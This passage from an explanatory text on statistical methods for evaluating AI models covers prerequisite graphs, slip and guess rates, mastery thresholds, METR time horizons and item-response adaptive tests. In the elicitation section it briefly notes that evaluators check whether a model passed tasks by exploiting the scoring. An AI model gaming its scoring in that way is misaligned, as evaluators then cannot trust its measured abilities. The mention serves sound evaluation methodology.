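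Steiner and Hochweber set a stricter test, using four small prerequisite graphs about linear functions from Swiss secondary-school mathematics, with 23 tasks and 50 skill states in all. In September 2026 they showed each of the 50 states to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and asked which tasks a student in that state could learn next. An answer was correct only if it named every task in the state's outer fringe and no others. They used four versions of the prompt, each with the tasks listed in two orders, for a total of 2,400 responses.

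| What the model received | Exact sets, all domains | Slope of a line | Linear modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task descriptions only | 61.3% | 36.4% | 58.3% |
| Descriptions, and an instruction to work out the prerequisites first | 62.8% | 25.8% | 60.1% |
| Descriptions and the prerequisite graph | 96.3% | 98.5% | 94.6% |
| Descriptions and a list of all allowed states | 98.2% | 99.2% | 97.1% |

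The models were much better at applying a prerequisite graph than at supplying one. Three of the six got every set right when the prompt included the prerequisites. Asking the models to write out the prerequisites first made no clear difference overall, with a gain of 1.5 percentage points (95 per cent interval −3.2 to 6.3). Accuracy fell from 76 to 70 per cent for Claude Fable 5, the most accurate model when given only descriptions, and rose from 51 to 63 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

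When the models worked out the prerequisites themselves, on average about 20 per cent of the tasks they named were not yet available to the student, which suggests that they had missed some prerequisites. They also left out about 15 per cent of the available tasks, as they would if they had invented prerequisites, an error that is more dangerous in an adaptive test than missing them.

Steiner and Hochweber calculated the 62.8 per cent from the next steps, not from the arrows in the graphs, and a single wrong arrow can make the next steps wrong for several states. Some of the errors may also be reasonable disagreements, since the reference graphs describe an intended teaching sequence and other sequences may be equally defensible. These caveats are of little help to someone evaluating AI models, because even a perfect copy of the Swiss graphs would describe how students are meant to progress.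 The text that language models learn from is likewise mostly about human learners.

The answers were also somewhat unstable. When the same model was given the same state with the tasks in a different order, it gave the same set in 85.25 per cent of cases. Steiner and Hochweber did not repeat identical prompts, so some of the variation may be random rather than due to task order. An evaluator could ask for a graph several times and keep the arrows that recur, but this would not remove mistakes that the model repeats.

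A language model is therefore more useful for proposing arrows than for deciding which ones to keep. An evaluator can have a language model draft the graph, ask experts about the doubtful arrows, and then check each arrow against the answers of models that attempted both items. An ordinary program can then apply the graph without a language model, computing the allowed states and next steps exactly.

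## Inferring a skill state from a few noisy answers

A student who can add fractions sometimes writes down the wrong sum, and a language model that can't add them sometimes picks the right option out of four. A tester can't rule out a state just because one answer contradicts it, so an adaptive test gives each allowed state a probability and raises or lowers it after every answer.

### A slip rate and a guess rate for each item

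The most widely used way of doing this is the *basic local independence model*, according to Noventa, Ye and colleagues, in *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models*. Each item q has a slip rate β<sub>q</sub>, the chance of failing it despite having the skill, and a guess rate η<sub>q</sub>, the chance of passing it without the skill. (Here each skill has one kind of item, so q can stand for either.)

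| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skill is in the state | 1 − β<sub>q</sub> | β<sub>q</sub> |
| Skill is not in the state | η<sub>q</sub> | 1 − η<sub>q</sub> |

The probability of a whole pattern of answers is the product of these entries. If K is the test-taker's state and R is the set of items answered correctly, then

P(R | K) = ∏<sub>q in K and R</sub> (1 − β<sub>q</sub>) × ∏<sub>q in K, not R</sub> β<sub>q</sub> × ∏<sub>q in R, not K</sub> η<sub>q</sub> × ∏<sub>q in neither</sub> (1 − η<sub>q</sub>)

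An adaptive test multiplies the answer probabilities for only the items it has asked. Suppose a model gets percentages (c) right, percentage change (d) wrong and table reading (b) right, and every error rate is 0.1. If the model is in state {a, b, c}, the probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. If it is in state {a, c}, the right answer on b must be a guess, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081.

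Multiplying in this way requires *local independence*, meaning that once we know the state, one answer doesn't help us predict another. Stefanutti and colleagues call this the model's most important assumption in *The BLIM, the DINA, and Their Polytomous Extensions*. The model also assumes that an item's slip rate is the same in every state that contains the skill, and that its guess rate is the same in every state that lacks it. The two rates must add up to less than 1, or a right answer would be no more likely from a test-taker with the skill than from one without it.

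### Updating, choosing the next item and stopping

The test starts with a prior probability π(K) for each state, based on earlier test-takers or, if there are none, equal for all states. After each answer, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

new π(K) = π(K) × P(answer | K) / Σ<sub>L</sub> π(L) × P(answer | L)

where the sum runs over all allowed states L. Relative to the other states, a right answer multiplies the weight of every state containing q by (1 − β<sub>q</sub>)/η<sub>q</sub>. A wrong answer multiplies the weight of every state without q by (1 − η<sub>q</sub>)/β<sub>q</sub>. The order of the answers makes no difference to the result.

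Cosyn and colleagues report that in ALEKS, the teaching program built on the theory, these factors are about 35 for a right answer, 5 for a wrong one and 50 for clicking "I don't know". If right and wrong answers were the only possible responses, the first two factors would correspond to a slip rate of about 20 per cent and a guess rate of about 2 per cent. Most ALEKS questions ask students to type an answer, so a right answer is strong evidence of the skill, while a wrong one may be carelessness.

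To choose the next item under the *half-split rule*, the tester takes each skill, adds up the probabilities of all the states that contain it, and asks about the skill whose total is closest to 0.5. In *Assessing Mathematical Knowledge in a Learning Space*, Falmagne, Cosyn and colleagues also tried choosing the item that would most reduce the expected uncertainty about the state, but this took more computation and gave no better results. This result may not hold for a test that mixes multiple-choice and open questions, because the half-split rule ignores how noisy each item is.

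ALEKS would ideally stop when the probability that the student has each skill is above 80 per cent or below 20 per cent. In practice, about 97 per cent of its college placement assessments run to the limit of 29 adaptive questions, although the accuracy of their predictions changes little after the tenth. Matayoshi, a researcher at ALEKS, trained a neural network to predict an assessment's final result so that the assessment could stop early. Matayoshi estimated from more than 1.4 million assessments that this could cut the average length by over 26 per cent while keeping accuracy high.

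### Three questions about sales tables

Suppose the eight allowed states in the sales-table example are equally likely at first and every error rate is 0.1. The probability of each skill then changes as follows:

| Skill | At the start | After c right | After d wrong | After b right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| b: reading a table | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
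| c: percentages | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| d: percentage change | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| e: growth over several rows | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The half-split rule selects c first because its probability is exactly 0.5. After a right answer on c, the skill closest to 0.5 is d, at 0.45, so d is tested next. After a wrong answer on d, the closest is b, at 0.54. After the third answer, every skill's probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, so the test stops under the ALEKS cut-offs.

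With both error rates at 0.1, each answer that agrees with a state multiplies that state's relative weight by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The state {a, b, c} agrees with all three answers, so its weight is 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. Five states agree with two answers and have weight 81 each, while ∅ and {a} agree with one and have weight 9 each. The weights total 1,152, so {a, b, c} has probability 729/1,152, or about 0.63.

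Each verdict on a single skill is at least 84 per cent likely to be right, but the chance that all five are right is 63 per cent. If the tester asks new questions on c and d and gets the same results as before, that chance rises to 86 per cent.

Arithmetic is the most certain of the credited skills, even though no question tested it directly. Part of that certainty was there from the start, because six of the eight states contain a. The rest comes from the correct answer on percentages, which require arithmetic. The figure of 0.92 depends on the graph, because any state the graph excludes, such as {b, c}, starts with a probability of zero, and no answer can raise it.

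### When data cannot settle the error rates

An evaluator usually estimates the slip rates, guess rates and prior probabilities from the answers of many earlier test-takers. Sometimes no amount of such data can determine these parameters, because different sets of values predict the same frequency for every pattern of answers. If no two sets do, the parameters are *identifiable*. *Assessing the local identifiability of probabilistic knowledge structures* (Stefanutti, Heller and colleagues, 2012) counts two error rates per item plus one probability per state, minus one because the state probabilities add up to 1. The sales-table example has 17 parameters. Five answers can form 32 patterns, which supply 31 independent frequencies. That is more than the number of parameters, but it doesn't guarantee that they are identifiable.

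Even so, the data cannot determine the guess rate for arithmetic. Adding a to any allowed state gives another allowed state, and Noventa and colleagues explain that in such cases a change in the guess rate can be offset by a change in the state probabilities. Suppose the true error rates are 0.1 and the eight states are equally common, so that 75 per cent of models can do arithmetic. The answer patterns would appear in exactly the same proportions if the guess rate for arithmetic were 0.3 and only 67 per cent of models had the skill. Any guess rate from 0 to just under 0.5 fits equally well, with the share of models that can do arithmetic falling from 78 to 50 per cent as the guess rate rises.

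This uncertainty also affects inferred credit. With the same three answers as before, the probability that the skill state includes arithmetic ranges from 0.84 to 0.93, depending on which of these equally good fits the evaluator uses.

In any plain prerequisite graph, the data cannot determine the guess rate of a skill without prerequisites or the slip rate of a skill that no other skill requires. Other structures can have this problem too. The documentation for *blimit*, a University of Tübingen program that checks for it, includes an example with four items and six states in which the data can determine only 10 of the 13 parameters.

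Stefanutti and colleagues also give a four-item example that passes the test. Its states are ∅, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4}, as if items 1 and 2 tested one skill and items 3 and 4 tested another. This suggests that an evaluator should include more than one item per skill when collecting calibration data. Another remedy is to fix some rates in advance, for example by setting the guess rate to zero for questions with open answers. That is reasonable for students who have to work out a number, but riskier for a language model that may have memorised the answer.

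### How well the method predicts students' answers

ALEKS works with far larger domains than this example. The beginning algebra course that Falmagne and colleagues studied covers 250 kinds of problem and has about ten million states. In a part of arithmetic with 108 kinds of problem and 57,147 states, assessments took about 24 questions on average, compared with a minimum of 16 if answers were error-free. Tracking every state is impractical in large domains, so ALEKS divides the problems into smaller sets, assesses them in parallel and uses each answer to update all of them, as Doignon and Falmagne describe.

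The random extra question in each ALEKS assessment checks the program's inferences. Falmagne and colleagues compared students' answers to this question with the inferred states in 210,102 assessments. Students answered correctly 70 per cent of the time when the problem was in their inferred state, and incorrectly 87 per cent of the time when it was not.

The mean correlation between prediction and answer was 0.67, but this figure depends on the measure. Falmagne and colleagues used the tetrachoric coefficient, which assumes that a continuous, normally distributed quantity underlies each yes-or-no result, an assumption they concede is debatable here. Doignon and Falmagne summarise a similar analysis of 125,786 assessments, in which the median correlation was 0.68 by the tetrachoric coefficient but only 0.43 by the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

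Cosyn and colleagues report results for more recent courses:

| | Sixth-grade mathematics | College algebra | College placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra questions | 162,900 | 174,073 | 2,775,432 |
| Answered correctly | 39% | 32% | 51% |
| Correctly predicted | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| Answered correctly when ALEKS reported the skill as mastered | 79% | 74% | 84% |
| Answered correctly when ALEKS reported it as not mastered | 11% | 11% | 10% |

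These predictions are much better than always predicting the more common result, which would be right 61, 68 and 51 per cent of the time. Students still failed between 16 and 26 per cent of the questions on skills that ALEKS had credited to them. Some of those failures are slips and some are wrongly inferred skills, and one extra question is not enough to distinguish them. A tutoring program can tolerate such errors because it reassesses students as they learn.

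The placement data also cast doubt on constant error rates. Students answered about 70 per cent of questions correctly at the upper edge of their state and more on skills deeper inside. They got about 27 per cent right just outside the state and almost none far outside. If the rates were constant, students would do equally well on everything inside their state and equally badly on everything outside it. Cosyn and colleagues caution that mistakes in the prerequisite structure could explain part of this pattern. De Chiusole, Stefanutti and colleagues (2013) found in *Assessing Parameter Invariance in the BLIM* that the assumption of constant rates can fail even when the model fits the data very well.

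Most of this evidence comes from the makers of ALEKS. Four of the five people who wrote the 210,102-assessment study worked for the company, as did all four who wrote the later one. Some outside evidence comes from the University of Illinois, which began using ALEKS for mathematics placement in 2007. Doignon and Falmagne report that withdrawals from its introductory calculus course were 49 per cent lower that year than in 2006, and 81 per cent lower in 2008. But students could also use ALEKS to study and then retake the test, so better placement may not be the only cause.

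### Slips and guesses in a language model

These results are all about students, who normally answer a question once. An evaluator can give a language model the same prompt a hundred times and get varying answers, because models usually generate text partly at random. A slip rate of 0.1 could then mean that every model with the skill fails one attempt in ten, or that one such model in ten fails every attempt because of how the question is worded. Calibration data with one answer per model and item cannot distinguish these cases.

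Repeating a question helps if the model's errors are independent, but not if the model just repeats its first answer. Suppose the slip and guess rates are both 0.1. An evaluator who treats four wrong answers as independent multiplies the odds against the skill by 9<sup>4</sup>, or 6,561. If the model is only repeating its first answer, the right factor is 9.

Asking fresh versions of the question is safer. ALEKS has about 28,000 versions of one word problem on decimals, made by varying the amounts and choosing among five stories. Its researchers estimated slip rates from students who happened to get two versions of the same problem. An evaluator can deliberately give a model more than one version and sample its answer to each several times, to separate random variation from trouble with a particular wording.

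For a language model, a "guess" is any right answer given without the skill, whether by luck, by a surface pattern or from memory. On multiple-choice questions with four options, luck alone gives a guess rate of about 0.25. With that rate in the sales-table example, the same three answers give {a, b, c} a probability of only 0.44. The probability that the model has the arithmetic skill drops to 0.84, and the probability for percentages drops to 0.69, so the test would have to continue.

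Some success rates don't clearly fit either "mastered" or "not mastered". If a model solves 60 per cent of new percentage problems, it may have the skill and slip 40 per cent of the time, or lack it and guess right 60 per cent of the time. The evaluator has to choose a mastery threshold before the model can be in any skill state.

### Items that pass or fail together

Local independence fails when something other than the skill state affects several answers at once. If ten percentage questions share a template that a model misreads, it may fail all ten even though it can work out percentages. With a slip rate of 0.1, assuming independence puts the probability of ten slips at one in ten billion, so the calculated skill state will exclude percentages. Two models that Luo and colleagues found on Web of Lies show this kind of dependence, one right on every "Yes" item and the other on every "No"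 item.

Leaked questions cause the opposite error. Suppose that 10 per cent of the models without a skill saw a set of test questions in training and pass them all, while the rest always fail. The guess rate for each question is then 0.1. Now suppose that a model with even prior odds of having the skill passes three of these questions. An evaluator who assumes independence would put the probability of three lucky guesses at 0.001 and conclude that the model is 99.9 per cent likely to have the skill. But a model without the skill actually has a 0.1 probability of passing all three, so this model is only 88 per cent likely to have it. If the leak covers questions on several skills, the evaluator may also wrongly infer that the model has their prerequisites.

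*Estimation of careless error and lucky guess probabilities* extends the basic model to allow for dependence between items, using a method from research on medical diagnostic tests, and illustrates the extension with simulated data. An evaluator can also reduce the dependence by writing new questions and using several templates for each skill. Changing only the numbers in a question is not enough, because a model that has memorised the solution to a leaked question may still be able to apply the same steps.

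## Deciding what counts as mastery

A skill state lists each skill as present or absent. To assign a state to a model that solves 60 per cent of new percentage problems, the evaluator must first choose a *mastery threshold*, the success rate above which a model counts as having a skill.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Slip and guess rates don't remove the need for this choice. By setting both to 0.1, as in the sales-table example, the tester assumes that every model solves either 90 per cent of percentage questions or 10 per cent. If the 60 per cent model gets six out of ten questions right, even prior odds become 81 to 1 in favour of mastery, because 0.6 is closer to 0.9 than to 0.1. The tester is then 99 per cent sure that the model has the skill and dismisses the four failures as slips, although users will keep encountering such failures.

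A threshold also treats very different models alike. If it is set at 80 per cent, a model that succeeds 81 per cent of the time gets the same result as one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time, although the first fails 19 times as often. An improvement from 10 to 75 per cent doesn't change the result.

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, a study of how its coding agents perform in its own research. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and 25 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. If the threshold for mastery is a 20 per cent success rate, the agents have mastered all three skills. At 50 per cent they have mastered only the first, and at 80 per cent they have mastered none.

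The choice of threshold can create an order violation. Suppose a model correctly answers 70 per cent of arithmetic questions and 75 per cent of percentage questions. It has both skills at a threshold of 50 per cent and neither at 80, and the graph allows both results. At 72 per cent it has percentages without arithmetic, which the graph does not allow. A lower threshold for percentages than for arithmetic would produce such cases more often, so an evaluator checking a prerequisite should use the same threshold for both skills, and preferably try several.

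### Testing which side of the threshold a model is on

Ten successes in a row are weaker evidence than they look. A model with a true success rate of 0.80 manages them 11 per cent of the time. The *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, tells the tester when to stop collecting evidence. The tester picks two rates to distinguish, say 0.80 (not good enough) and 0.95 (good enough), and an acceptable error rate, say 5 per cent each way. A running score starts at zero and changes after each attempt:

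- a success adds ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.172
- a failure subtracts ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.386

The tester accepts the higher rate if the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944, and the lower rate if it reaches −2.944. One failure cancels about eight successes. A model can pass with 18 successes in a row, but one failure raises the minimum to 27 attempts. A third failure within the first ten attempts ends the test with a fail.

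Wald's formula for the average length divides the expected final score by the expected change per attempt. If the true rate is 0.80, this gives −2.65 / −0.140, or about 19 attempts. If the rate is 0.95, it gives 2.65 / 0.094, or about 28. The formula does not account for the last attempt usually carrying the score past the limit, so the exact averages are higher, at about 23 and 31. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 50 attempts.

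The test takes longest when a model's success rate is between the two rates. At 0.89, it takes about 45 attempts on average, and the model is about as likely to pass as to fail. High thresholds also require many attempts, since telling 0.98 from 0.99 takes roughly 700 to 900.

All these figures assume that attempts are independent, so each attempt needs a new question. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined repeated runs by 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. If task length alone determined a model's chance of success and the runs were independent, about 60 per cent of the sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83 per cent were. A tester who repeats one question 18 times may therefore learn much more about that question than about the skill.

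### Several steps, several attempts

If a task has five independent steps and each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all five succeed only 59 per cent of the time, since 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59.

| Success rate per step | All 5 steps succeed | All 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% |

A model that has mastered every step of a long task may therefore not have mastered the whole task. To complete a five-step task 90 per cent of the time, a model has to complete each step about 98 per cent of the time. Agents that notice and repair their own mistakes will have higher success rates than those in the table.

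The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts at one task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, and the chance that all k succeed is p<sup>k</sup>. A model with a 60 per cent success rate therefore has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and an 8 per cent chance of succeeding in all five.

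For a safety question, such as whether a model can find a way to break into a computer system, the right measure is usually whether it succeeds at least once. An attacker can keep trying and discard the failures, and a model that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50. This measure assumes that failed attempts do the attacker little harm and that the attacker can recognise a success. If the first failed attempt raises an alarm, the success rate on a single attempt matters more.

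Requiring success in all k attempts suits a question about deployment, especially if nobody checks the results. The evaluator METR (2026) says that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98 per cent to be worth automating, because errors are costly and hard to spot. At 98 per cent, the chance of getting 50 correct results in a row is only 36 per cent. Where a program can check each result, as in some coding work, users can try again after a failure, so at least one success is the better measure for deployment as well.

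Both formulas assume that the model has the same chance on every question. A 60 per cent success rate could instead mean that the model always solves 60 per cent of the questions and never solves the rest:

| | 60% chance on every question | Always solves 60% of questions, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in five | 99% | 60% |
| Five successes in five | 8% | 60% |

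In the right-hand case, more attempts don't help. The evaluator should look for what separates the two groups of questions, because the "skill" may be two skills, only one of which the model has.

Real models fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, a model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. Six failures out of six are compatible with a success rate as high as 39 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), so they don't show that a persistent attacker would fail.

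### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit, publishes the best-known measurements that turn AI success rates into a threshold. It orders tasks by how long they take people. A model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

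METR calculates a horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, as for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian examined, it uses an expert's figure instead.
2. The AI model attempts each task several times, and METR scores every run as a pass or a fail.
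3. METR fits a falling curve to the results, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>). Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β is the steepness of the curve.
4. The 50 per cent horizon is h. The 80 per cent horizon is the point where the curve passes through 0.8, which is h × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>.

METR's published time horizons for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and 25 minutes at 80 per cent (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply a β of about 0.8. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the horizon would be about 9 minutes at 90 per cent and 4 minutes at 95 per cent.

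The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By March 2026 it had reached about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, according to a note METR (2026) published that month. Using the larger task set it adopted early that year, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for models released since 2023. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and shows that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

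### How much depends on the cut-off

The horizons come from a fitted curve, which can differ from the actual success rate at a particular task length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when METR introduced the measure, succeeded on almost 60 per cent of tasks lasting one to two hours, according to *How to game the METR plot*. Its 50 per cent horizon was nevertheless 59 minutes, because it failed every task of two to four hours, which lowered the curve.

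Better results can also shorten a model's measured horizon. In its March note, METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Without the failures on short tasks, the best-fitting curve stays high for longer and then drops more steeply. An evaluator who looked only at the 50 per cent horizon would have judged the improved results to be worse.

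According to the same note, fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raises their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, estimates that METR's 80 per cent horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the curve. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is this wide partly because the suite had so few very long tasks.

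The growth rate is more dependable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

METR doesn't publish horizons for 99 per cent success, although that is closer to what many users need. In its January note, it estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. A model with a true success rate of 99 per cent has only a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tasks without a failure, so even a perfect score on a smaller set can't establish a higher rate at the 5 per cent level. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors, because if mistakes in the instructions or scoring made 2 per cent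 of them impossible, no model could reach 99 per cent.

Equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### The same threshold in different domains

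METR's headline horizons describe software work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and visual computer use. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, as the January note summarises. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on screen-based tasks. An evaluator therefore can't list "can do two-hour tasks" as a skill in a profile without naming the domain.

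The human baseline also varies. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates 50 and 80 per cent horizons for a set of mathematical programming problems, and warns that they depend on the choice of human baseline, the family of tasks and the mix of attempts available for each model.

Many tasks have no automatic pass or fail, so someone has to decide what is good enough. METR's November update included some of these, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A profile that defined mastery as useful work would not show that improvement, while one that used METR's bar might list a skill that METR's staff could not yet use.

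The research group Epoch AI required models to meet the standard it expects of employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met that standard. The six included the top two models on Epoch's general capability index.

### Prompts, tools and budgets

A success rate measures a model in a particular set-up. Finding a set-up that brings out what a model can do is called *elicitation*. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Before running the main tasks, METR fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Afterwards, it checks whether the model had enough tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and whether the model passed any tasks by exploiting the scoring.

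Changing only the prompt can move a model above or below a mastery threshold. In Steiner and Hochweber's tests, adding an instruction to work out the prerequisites first would make Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview count as having mastered the skill at a threshold of 60 per cent. The same instruction would make Claude Fable 5 no longer count as having mastered it at a threshold of 75 per cent.

A larger computing budget can do the same by allowing more attempts. Suppose a model solves each problem 60 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent. If a reliable checker can pick out a correct answer, two attempts raise the rate to 84 per cent. Without a checker, the model can give its most common answer. On yes-or-no questions, a vote among five answers is right 68 per cent of the time, and a vote among 25 is right 85 per cent. But voting lowers the success rate of a model that is right less than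 half the time. With 25 votes, a rate of 40 per cent falls to 15 per cent.

Tools can change which skill an item measures, as when a model runs code instead of working out percentages itself. Solving the problem with code is a real ability if users will also have the tool, but the evaluator has to allow the tool on the arithmetic questions too. Otherwise the model may appear to have mastered percentages but not arithmetic only because the set-up changed between the two tests.

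A model that fails with a small budget may pass with a larger one, so a buyer should test a model with the prompt, tools and budget that the finished product will have. Tests for thresholds that trigger safety measures should use the strongest set-up that a determined attacker could put together.

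## Adaptive tests that place a model on one ability scale

Most adaptive tests that researchers have built for language models place each model on an ability scale, rather than using mastery thresholds to list skills as present or absent. A short test like this can replace a benchmark with thousands of questions if the evaluator wants only the overall result.

### Three curves

In item response theory, θ stands for a model's ability and b for an item's difficulty, both on the same scale. Zero is usually the average ability of the test-takers used for calibration, and one unit is the standard deviation of their abilities. Three curves for the chance of a right answer are in common use:

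| Curve | Chance of a right answer | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>) | difficulty b |
| Two-parameter | 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>) | discrimination a, how steeply the chance rises with ability |
| Three-parameter | c + (1 − c) / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>) | a floor c, the chance of success at very low ability |

On the first two curves, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of success. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 per cent on the one-parameter curve and 88 per cent on a two-parameter curve with a = 2. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth parameter, a ceiling below 1 on the chance of success, for items that even the strongest models sometimes fail. The floor and ceiling correspond to the guess and slip rates of knowledge space theory. In that theory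 the chance of success jumps when the test-taker acquires the skill, whereas on these curves it rises gradually with ability.

The choice of curve also determines how much each right answer counts. With the one-parameter curve, models that answer the same items and have the same number right get the same ability estimate, whichever items those were. With the two-parameter curve, each right answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination.

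*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. Two models each answered 83.3 per cent of the items correctly, but one received an ability score of 1.2 and the other 0.6. The higher-rated model did better on the harder items, which in this benchmark are also better at separating strong models from weak ones. Since the totals were equal, it must have failed more of the easier items than the other model. The ability scores show which model is stronger overall, but not that the stronger model is less reliable on easy questions.

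### Choosing the next item

*Fisher information* measures how much an answer to an item is expected to narrow down the ability estimate. If p is the chance of a right answer at the current estimate and p′ is the slope of the curve there, then

I(θ) = (p′)² / (p(1 − p))

For the two-parameter curve, an item's Fisher information is a²p(1 − p), which peaks at a²/4 when the item's difficulty equals the model's ability. For the three-parameter curve, it is a²(p − c)²(1 − p) / ((1 − c)²p).

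Suppose the current estimate of a model's ability is 0.5, and the tester can choose among four invented items:

| Item | Discrimination | Difficulty | Floor | Chance of a right answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| D | 2 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The tester asks item B, although the model will probably fail it. Selecting only for a success chance near 50% would lead the tester to choose item A, which provides less than a third as much information as B because it discriminates poorly. Item C would provide 1.0 if nobody could guess the answer. Item D is so easy that this model will almost certainly answer it correctly.

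The *standard error* of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information so far. If it was 0.5 before item B, the total information was 4. If that uncertainty is treated as a bell curve, a right answer on B raises the most probable ability from 0.5 to about 0.80, and a wrong answer lowers it to about 0.39. The right answer moves the estimate further because it was less expected. Either way, the standard error falls to about 0.45.

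The tester then recalculates the information of every remaining item at the new estimate and chooses again. The test stops when the standard error falls to a set limit. A limit of 0.3 requires total information of about 11, and a limit of 0.1 requires 100.

### ATLAS and Fluid Benchmarking

ATLAS, which Li and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results. For each of five benchmarks, they calibrated three-parameter curves on 3,467 to 4,680 models and kept 386 to 521 others for testing. Fitting thousands of items at once would take too much computation, so they fitted the items in groups of at least 100. They could put the groups on a common scale because every model had answered every item.

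The test begins at an ability of 0 with the item whose difficulty is closest to that. After each answer, ATLAS updates the estimate, finds the five most informative remaining items and picks one of them at random, so that models don't all receive the same questions. It asks at least 30 items and at most 500. With a standard error limit of 0.1, the results were:

| Benchmark | Items available | Items asked, on average | Ability error | Ability error, 100 random items | Accuracy error (points) | Accuracy error, 100 random items (points) |
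|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The ability error is the average distance between the ability estimated from the short test and the ability estimated from all available items. The accuracy error is the average distance between a model's actual percentage score and the one predicted from the short test.

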